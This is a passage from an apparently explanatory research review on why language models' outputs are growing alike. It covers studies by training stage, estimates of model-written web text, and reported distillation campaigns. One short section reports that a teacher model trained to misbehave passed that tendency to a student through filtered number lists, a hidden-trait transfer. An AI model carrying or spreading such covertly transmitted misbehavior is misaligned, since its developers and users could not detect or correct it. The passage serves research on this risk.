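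They also found that the better a model handled a language, the more uniform its repeated answers were compared with people's. They measured competence by having 21 of the models translate about 1,000 sentences from English into each of the other languages. Basque, one of the three languages the models translated into worst, had the smallest gap between models and people. If the same relationship holds from one release to the next, models may lose variety in more languages as they learn to write them better. But the study covers a single point in time and can't show that improving a model's command of a language makes its answers more uniform.

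The human baseline has only about three answers per prompt. Volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language, so differences between languages may partly reflect different topics. Ten of the 13 languages are European. For five of the Qwen models, the researchers also included the reasoning written before each answer, which may have affected how similar those models appeared.

### Styles that remain recognizable

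To study individual writing habits, Rudnicka and Juzek reused a 2024 collection of essays that six models wrote about climate, global warming, math anxiety, and health misinformation. In 2026 they gave the same prompts to six other models, mostly newer, and collected up to 1,000 essays per topic from each. They then compared how often each model used the 150 most frequent words in the health misinformation essays.

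In a principal component analysis, the combination of word frequencies that varied most accounted for 37.6% of the variation and divided the models largely by age, although the analysis did not use dates. All six models in the 2024 collection fell on one side, and five of the six in the 2026 collection fell on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, was released in mid-2024, so it fits the pattern.

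The older essays had a formal style built on nouns, with frequent use of words such as *individuals*, *information*, *professionals* and *promote*. The newer ones were more direct and argumentative, with more use of *because*, *not*, *but*, *real* and *truth*. Negative contractions such as *don't* also became more common. These are the rates per million words for some of the models:

| Model | Collection | All contractions | Negatives (*don't*) | Forms with *is* or *has* (*it's*) |
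|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 120 | 13 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 | 242 | 784 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 | 723 | 351 |
| Claude Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 | 29 | 2,041 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 | 14,549 | 9,225 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 | 1,358 | 153 |

The GPT and Claude lineages both moved toward negative contractions, but the difference between them grew much larger. Models can therefore share a trend without becoming alike. The word-frequency analysis also suggests divergence. The six models in the 2024 collection fell within a range of about 5.5 units on the main axis, while the five newest models spanned more than 9.

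Each model's profile was also stable. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran Mistral 7B twice more with different random numbers, the two new profiles were almost the same as each other and close to the original. But the word-frequency analysis covered only one topic, and the two collections contain models from mostly different companies. Llama appears only in the first and Gemini only in the second, so the differences between the collections aren't due to time alone.

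Some recent models can tell which company's model wrote a text, which suggests that models have not lost their individual styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five recent models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They presented the texts one at a time and asked which model had written each, without offering a list of candidates. Three of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

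In their explanations, they consistently associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with piled-up adjectives and stock phrases. The models also differed in punctuation, such as the spaces around Claude's dashes.

The same three models did much worse on texts from the other eight developers, naming the right developer for 12% to 35% of them. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. These mistakes match public reports of distillation. Anthropic has named Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba among the companies that distilled Claude, and Elon Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

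A wrong guess may mean only that a model doesn't recognize a newer one and falls back on a familiar name. Desai and colleagues think this explains most cases in which the three models attributed texts to Claude that came from open-weight models other than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, since the models' explanations cited few of Claude's distinctive habits. But the three models noted Claude's dry wit far more often in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. Fable 5.2 had also correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot.

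Kimi's move toward Claude's style in particular is better evidence that one company's text shaped another's model than a general rise in similarity would be. Similar post-training might make two assistants alike in some ways, but it wouldn't obviously make Kimi resemble Claude more than GPT.

### Why release order cannot identify a cause

Studies of release order can establish that newer models write differently from older ones, and by how much. They can also disprove the claim that every lineage is moving in the same direction by finding an exception, such as Claude's fifth generation. But as the amount of model-written text on the web changed between 2023 and 2026, companies also changed their models' size, human training data, post-training and default settings. Anything that rose steadily over those years would be correlated with a steady trend in style, whether or not it caused the trend.

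Researchers can't separate these causes as long as most companies don't disclose their use of synthetic text. Patel and colleagues compared only models from different providers to reduce the influence of shared data and designs, but they acknowledge that their method can't account for hidden distillation or common training sources. Rudnicka and Juzek suggest that major developers may buy text from the same suppliers, so a change in what the suppliers offer would alter many companies' models at once. The models' styles would then shift together even if no model trained on another's output.

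The new style of the 2026 models is unlikely to have come mainly from older AI text on the web. Training mainly on that text would probably have preserved or exaggerated the formal style of the 2024 models, but the 2026 models studied moved away from it. Distillation from more recent models could still have spread the new style.

DeepSeek's two versions also show that training on synthetic text doesn't by itself determine the result. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on the output of its reasoning model R1, and V3-0324 often gave the same answer every time. V3.2's training history also included model-written reasoning, but it ranked third of 105 for unusual answers. Parikh concludes that the rest of the training recipe must matter too.

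## Which stage of training narrows the output

Researchers can find out when a model's answers lose variety by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. Most companies release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after every stage for its Olmo models and for Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists four checkpoints for the 8-billion-parameter version: the base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. All four share the same base training, so a difference between them points to the later stages.

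In most of these tests, variety drops most during supervised fine-tuning, often because the model settles on answers the base model already favored. Preference training sometimes reduces variety more, depending on the data and on how researchers measure it.

### One-word answers after each stage

Parikh ran each of the 96 prompts in the One-Word Census 20 times on several sets of checkpoints. The table gives the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 released models, and the entropy of each checkpoint's own answers.

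| Model | Stage | Matches the modal answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Base | 23% | 3.19 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 1.35 |
| | Preference training | 58% | 1.15 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 25% | 3.04 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 1.87 |
| | Preference training | 43% | 1.49 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 42% | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 5% | 3.92 |
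| | Supervised fine-tuning | 22% | 2.93 |
| | Preference training | 19% | 2.88 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 18% | 3.00 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the output the most in all three models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, it cut the effective number of answers from about nine to two and a half, and the later stages changed little. After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 gave the common answers slightly less often.

Part of the first step is an artifact, because a base model may not answer the question. Parikh therefore ran a control that required no answers. For each category, it compared the probabilities that a base model assigned to the released models' most common answers, about six words. The base models ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning strengthened the preference, raising the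 modal answer's share of those words' total probability from 44% to 58%.

Fine-tuning may therefore lock in a preference that the base model already had. But the control can't show that a base model prefers *oak* to every other tree, because all the candidates were words that released models often choose.

*Serendipity* fits this account less well. When asked to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 valid answers. After fine-tuning, it was the top answer at 14%, and later training reduced this to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in some of them it is the most frequent output of an imaginary random-word tool. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

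### Preferences already present in the base model

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and the older Olmo 2 7B made 15 random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They started each answer with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally," and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

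The numbers the base models produced most often depended heavily on the opening. One opening might produce mostly 7s and another mostly 1s. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening hardly mattered, and the model's outputs closely matched the base model's pattern for one particular opening. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a crystal growing from a seed. Later training further raised the probability of the seed pattern's main options, to about 43% more than in the base model for Olmo 2 and 28% more for Tülu 3.

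A seed pattern from one family's base model also predicted where the other family's model would settle. This could explain how losing variety makes different models alike, as each drops its less favored answers and keeps the same favorites. But each seed was the closest match from a search of 100 patterns, so some resemblance was likely by chance. The later concentration also did not appear for numbers between 1 and 500.

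The resulting preferences can be extreme. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the assistants tested in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the model's scores made the favorite over a million times as likely as the alternative. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave it about a thousand times as likely.

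Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can introduce a preference as well as reveal one. They added one metaphor about each of five topics, including time, to the 30 described earlier. If the added metaphor used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's later answers, depending on the topic. If it used the model's sixth choice, the figure was 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt a food image, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

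They concluded that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens that conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor among roughly a thousand examples were enough to teach it. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger and can repeat a pattern thousands of times. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

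Base models can also converge without fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues began the text with "Sure! Happy to help," the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared it to a thief, at 85% and 76% respectively. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

### Evidence for preference training

Early on, researchers suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a reward that predicts people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues (2024), whom Parikh credits with establishing the effect, found that this method helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but made their output less diverse. Many developers have since changed their methods, so the finding is more useful as a starting point than as a description of current models.

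In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) attributes the narrowing to preference training in particular. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. For Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, all ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4% after preference training.

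Those percentages represent zero, three and eight questions. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so by that measure the two stages contributed almost equally. Preference training reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token more than twice as much as fine-tuning did, which is stronger evidence for Liu's view.

Tülu 3 didn't show the same result. Its average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after preference training and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B had the largest loss in the study, from 9.26 groups to 3.58, but its developer published no checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant.

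Results from other measures also conflict on which stage narrows the output more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%.

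Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a reason for such disagreements: the loss depends on the data as well as the method. They compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B. Think reasons step by step before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and preference training. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and computer code to stories. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning, measured by embedding distance, remained after each stage:

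| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety. The second round of fine-tuning raised variety from 38% to 62% of the original level, and preference training then caused the largest loss in Instruct's own training. Karouzos and colleagues think variety probably recovered because Instruct's fine-tuning answers came from a broader mix of sources than Think's, which came from two models. They acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model might widen its output regardless of where the answers come from.

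RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was much less capable than Think. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can also narrow output. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that this stage improved Tülu 3.1's results on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem but worsened them with 256, as one would expect if the model no longer used less common approaches.

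Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

### Why the measures disagree

According to a study that Parikh cites, post-training concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, which is the only part a one-word answer records. Liu's groups depend on spelling and length. In a sample of 50 questions, Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 32% of the questions when answers were limited to 40 tokens, and to 8% when the limit was 200.

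Whole answers can also change in ways that one-word answers don't. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 answers per checkpoint to each of the 100 chat prompts used in the Hivemind study. In Tülu 3 8B, preference training raised the average similarity between answers from 0.706 to 0.802, although it moved the model slightly away from the usual one-word answers. In the two Olmo 3 models, the similarity was already about 0.8 after fine-tuning and rose by only about 0.03 afterward.

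Fortier and colleagues say the convergence is already pronounced after fine-tuning, but this is doubtful for Tülu 3. Its similarity of 0.706 is no higher than Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline for answers with different ideas, though that baseline came from other prompts. Fortier and colleagues also left base models out of this part of their study, so it can't show how much fine-tuning contributed.

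Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over its whole post-training, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The low starting score for word sequences may partly reflect repetition, because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures and the test used 0.6. Even so, in these experiments, a loss of variety in ideas doesn't imply an equal loss of variety in style.

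### How post-training can favor one kind of answer

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for missing any common kind of example, so the model learns to cover them all. If the examples all come from one or two models with similar habits, covering them still produces narrow output.

Most reinforcement learning methods combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the version the model started from, called the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible result under both pressures:

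$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau}}{Z}$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is the reference model's probability for answer *a*, *V*(*a*) is the reward, *τ* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model begins 60% of its essays with a definition and 40% with an anecdote, and the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9:

| Strength of the penalty (*τ*) | Essays that begin with a definition |
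|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward nearly eliminates anecdotes. Their probability never reaches zero, which counts as avoiding collapse in the paper that derives the formula, but few users would ever see an anecdote.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make such a concentrated result the goal of training, whatever algorithm developers use to reach it. One such setting is a weak penalty. Another is equal reward for all correct answers, which leaves the reference model's preferences among those answers unchanged. If the reference model favors one correct method over another by 99 to 1, the formula keeps that ratio. The textbook contrasts fine-tuning's broad coverage with reinforcement learning's tendency to settle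 on one high-reward kind of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues found that replacing the usual penalty with one based on the broader measure doesn't by itself solve the problem.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward. A model that always gives one excellent answer scores as well as a model that varies among ten equally good ones, so the reward gives no incentive for variety. In that account, the penalty only restrains the collapse.

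Human ratings can also push a model toward familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this preference typicality bias. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the bias, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

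The formula shows what such a bias does. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of *α* times the logarithm of each answer's probability under the reference model. The best possible result is then

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}$$

If *α* equals *τ*, training squares the original probabilities before rescaling them. A form with a 60% share rises to 69%, as it would with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but the change is part of the model. This also produces the majority rule from dialect research, and it would make models more alike wherever the same form is most common in their base models. Real models don't always follow this pattern. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some give more varied answers than the human data they are supposed to match.

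### How DeepSeek's later training widened its output

DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base lineage but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3.2 sometimes named *Esperanto* as a language and *Charleston* as a dance.

Much of the gap came from V3.2's more varied sampling. Parikh also reran part of an earlier version of the test with both models on the same hosting service and found the same contrast, so a difference in hosting didn't cause it.

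DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to train the earlier line and using a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes. It shows that developers can widen a model's output without training a new base model. The effect didn't last, since the two V4 models in the census scored 1.81 and 1.89 bits.

### Likeness without a chain of models

The stage-by-stage results support the view that much of the similarity between models could arise without repeated training on each other's text. Post-training seems to strengthen preferences that many base models already share.

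These experiments don't fully separate that explanation from the influence of other models' text. The base models that Parikh, Fortier and Samanta tested all date from 2024 or later, so their training data may have included text written by assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's base model converged with less prompting because it had been trained on more assistant-style examples.

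The fine-tuning answers may be synthetic too. Think lost the most variety at a stage that trained it on answers from other developers' models. Karouzos and colleagues had no version fine-tuned on human answers to the same prompts, so they could not measure how much of the loss came from using synthetic answers. Parikh proposes a smaller test, in which one open base model is fine-tuned with and without the synthetic examples that contain a word such as *serendipity*, to see whether it still learns to overuse the word when those examples are removed.

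## How much model-written text reaches new models

Models also train on each other's outputs outside laboratory simulations. Developers scrape web pages that models wrote and text that people wrote with a chatbot's help, and they deliberately train on other models' answers. Researchers can estimate how much of the text on the web comes from models, but not how much of that text companies train on.

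### Estimates for the web

Recent estimates of how much web text is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, partly because they count different pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled Common Crawl, which holds old pages as well as new ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites when they first entered the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counted only articles with a publication date.

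| Study | Pages counted | Date | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
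| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | Up to 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite counted articles that are mainly model-written, while the other studies also counted pages that models had edited. The two 35% figures measure different things because one covers more than three years of pages and the other covers a single month's. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random sample of the web.

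Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the model-written share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. These results can both be right. If half of all new pages are model-written, the overall share keeps rising as new pages accumulate. Graphite also counted only articles, which leaves out shop pages and other kinds of pages.

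### What detector errors do to the numbers

All these estimates depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of model-written text. A detector misses some model-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If it flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and catches a share *b* of model-written ones, the true share is

$$\theta=\frac{f-a}{b-a}$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. It caught about 73% of fully model-written English text in tests. If it flagged 27% of English-only pages today, the true share of model-written pages would be about 33%.

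The correction is less reliable for other pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mix English with another language. At that rate, about 60% of its flags on such pages in August 2026 would be wrong. In languages other than English, it detected only 36% of model-written test texts, so the estimate of 17% for those pages is nearly three times the share it flagged. If it detects half of such texts, the estimate falls to about 12%. The second detector, which scored only pages containing English, performed barely better than chance on web pages. Visokay and colleagues' narrow range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore depends mostly on one detector and on their assumptions about its errors.

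Pew also used Open Pangram but got a much lower figure for English pages, 10%. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so with a 1% false-alarm rate and the same 73% catch rate would raise the figure only to about 13%. The two teams also used different thresholds for flagging text. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which made up 42% of the archive, and removed menus and similar clutter from the rest. Pew analyzed each page's whole body text. It is unclear how much each difference matters, so the share for English pages remains uncertain by a factor of two or three.

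Graphite used three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. They also missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with recent models. But Graphite didn't test the detectors on model-written drafts that a person had edited.

### From web pages to training data

A developer who favors well-known sites will collect less model-written text than these averages suggest. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many important sites link to them. Models had written 11.6% of the pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia, and 27.5% in the bottom group. The share was about 30% on .com domains and 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Even carefully edited sources contain some model-written text. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that detectors flagged over 5% of new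 English articles when set to flag 1% of older ones.

Model habits are visible in the text that developers collect. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues compared uses per 10,000 words:

| Feature | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
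| Words such as *delve* and *tapestry* | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The words that models favor spread first and then leveled off, while em dashes became common later. One would expect this pattern if successive models with different habits wrote the pages.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant sign that the web's style is becoming more uniform. Websites were slightly more alike in style in months with more model-written text (correlation 0.24, *p* = 0.17), but with only 33 months of data, a correlation below about 0.34 could not have reached significance. They also analyzed only the longest paragraph of each page, which leaves out headings and most lists.

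### Testing a whole collection for synthetic text

A developer with a collection of unknown origin may want to know how contaminated it is before training on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test that needs no access to the models that wrote the text. It measures three things: the variety of vocabulary, how quickly word sequences become rarer down a ranked list, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Models tend to disagree less about model-written text. The test then calculates

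$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here *f* contains the three measurements, *μ* contains their averages in text from before the spread of language models, and *Σ* describes how much they normally vary together. A high score means the collection is unusual in some direction, which is useful because self-training doesn't always reduce vocabulary variety. In Liu's GPT-2 experiment, the type-token ratio rose.

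Myakala and colleagues tested a score for detecting model-written text on model families that had no part in the scoring. A model-written document scored higher than a human-written one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the family. Each test used just 12 documents of each kind, and the largest model had 135 million parameters. When the contamination came from crude, repetitive templates, vocabulary alone ranked collections by contamination better than the full score did (correlations of 0.97 versus 0.93).

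The researchers haven't tried the method on text from several generations of retraining or compared it with ordinary detectors. The method is also slow. Scoring a billion tokens on a single processor core without batching would take 150 to 300 days, and developers train on trillions. The design is promising, but there is little evidence so far that it would work on a modern training set.

### Deliberate training on other models' answers

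Developers have openly trained on model output for years. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on millions of answers with explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Microsoft also trained Phi-1.5 partly on synthetic "textbooks," and Vu and colleagues note that the documentation for Phi-3 lists model-generated data too. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train V3-0324. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

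Distilling a competitor's model is harder to document. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

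These numbers are small compared with the trillions of tokens in base training but large compared with a fine-tuning set such as Olmo 3.1's, which contained 2.15 million examples. Most of the tested models lost the most variety during fine-tuning, so a few million distilled answers could affect a model's style more than a much larger amount of scraped text.

In September 2026, three US agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI say that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The claim about Moonshot fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that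 three leading models mistook most of Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

Other details are less reliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The list may include models used to train later versions.

On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China had already threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and account records can show what a company collected but not what it trained on. The records may also miss some of the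 traffic, because companies can buy other people's chatbot conversations from third parties, which Martindale describes as harder to stop.

### What distillation passes on besides style

Distillation can transfer skills such as coding and step-by-step reasoning, which the agencies list among the aims of these campaigns. But Anthropic says that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

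It can also transfer hidden traits, as in the owl experiment described earlier, from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025). The teacher's output was lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any that broke a strict format. The student still named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher trained to misbehave also passed on that tendency, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

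Cloud and colleagues explain mathematically why the effect generally requires a shared base model. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This guarantee does not hold if their starting weights differ, because the same output reflects different internal settings in each model.

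This route should therefore matter little when one company distills an unrelated company's model. Whatever Kimi K3 learned from Claude probably came from the words themselves. But a developer who builds a new release on an earlier model's weights could pass on that model's preferences through text that looks neutral. Cloud and colleagues tested likes, dislikes and misbehavior, so we don't yet know whether habits of style spread in the same way.

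### Through human writers

People also carry model habits into new training data, by accepting a chatbot's edits or by picking up its vocabulary. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this mathematically. A writer's style *p<sub>i</sub>* is a set of frequencies, such as how often the writer chooses *crucial* over *important*. In each round, the writer moves part of the way toward a mixture of a personal preference *r<sub>i</sub>* and the model's style *q*:

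$$p_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_i+\alpha\left[(1-\lambda)\,r_i+\lambda q\right]$$

*α* is the speed of adaptation, and *λ* is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer prefers *crucial* 10% of the time and another 50%, the model uses it 90% of the time, and *λ* is 0.5. If the model never changes, the writers settle at 50% and 70%, and the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

If the developer keeps retraining the model on the two writers' text, the model settles at 30%, the average of their preferences, and the writers settle at 20% and 40%, still 20 points apart. When everyone conforms equally, retraining changes the shared norm but not how much people differ. When some conform more than others, the model ends up closer to the preferences of those who conform least, because the others' text mostly repeats what the model already does.

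This result is fairly hopeful, but it assumes that writers' preferences never change. If people come to like the model's style, nothing reverses the shift toward it. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer gains clarity and polish while all readers share the loss of variety. They illustrate the theory with simulations, not data on real writers.

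The best-known measured change is in scientific writing. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites work by Kobak and colleagues on abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. After chatbots became available, the use of *delve*, *crucial* and *significant* rose more sharply than the use of pandemic-related words had. Word counts can't show whether researchers pasted in a model's sentences or had started to write like one, but a model trained on the abstracts would learn the same words either way.

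Detectors probably miss some of the model influence that reaches new models through human writing. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on texts that people had written together with current models, with the model typically supplying about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and the second detector flagged 34%. If a writer has only absorbed a model's vocabulary, a detector should classify the text as human, which is correct for authorship but hides the model's influence.

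Machine-translated text could reach new models before chatbot text did. Vanmassenhove notes that machine translation produced a substantial part of the multilingual web. In earlier experiments by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, systems translating into French favored the masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared altogether.

### What companies don't disclose

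Vu and colleagues show that developers now disclose less about their training data. Meta named its sources for the first Llama model, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, but described the data for Llama 4 only as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI gave no information about the data for GPT-4. Vu and colleagues found no specific lists of sources in reports published after 2023, and suggest that copyright lawsuits may be the reason. Olmo 3 is a later exception, because its developer published the training data itself.

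The limit that Wei and colleagues proved depends heavily on the synthetic share. When all models draw equally on one another's output, it is 81% of the diversity between human datasets at a synthetic share of 10%, 58% at the web's estimated 24%, and 25% at 50%. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these shares is closest to the truth for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Besides the share of model-written text in the training data, an outsider would need to know which models wrote it, at what temperature, which answers the developer kept, and how many times the new model trained on them. A better count of web pages can't supply any of this, because developers choose and reweight the pages they scrape, and many distilled answers never appear on the web.

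## Whether viewpoints narrow along with style

Models can sound alike without reaching the same conclusions, so evidence about phrasing and layout doesn't show whether viewpoints are narrowing too. Models present a smaller range of claims and values than people or web pages do, but the largest study of claims found that newer releases mostly cover a wider range than older ones. In small retraining experiments, some political views became rarer.

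### Measuring perspective apart from wording

Embedding similarity reflects shared topics and vocabulary as well as shared ideas, so researchers use other methods to study perspective. They may break answers into separate claims and count the distinct ones, or give a model an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four models, in seven languages, 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and moral values.

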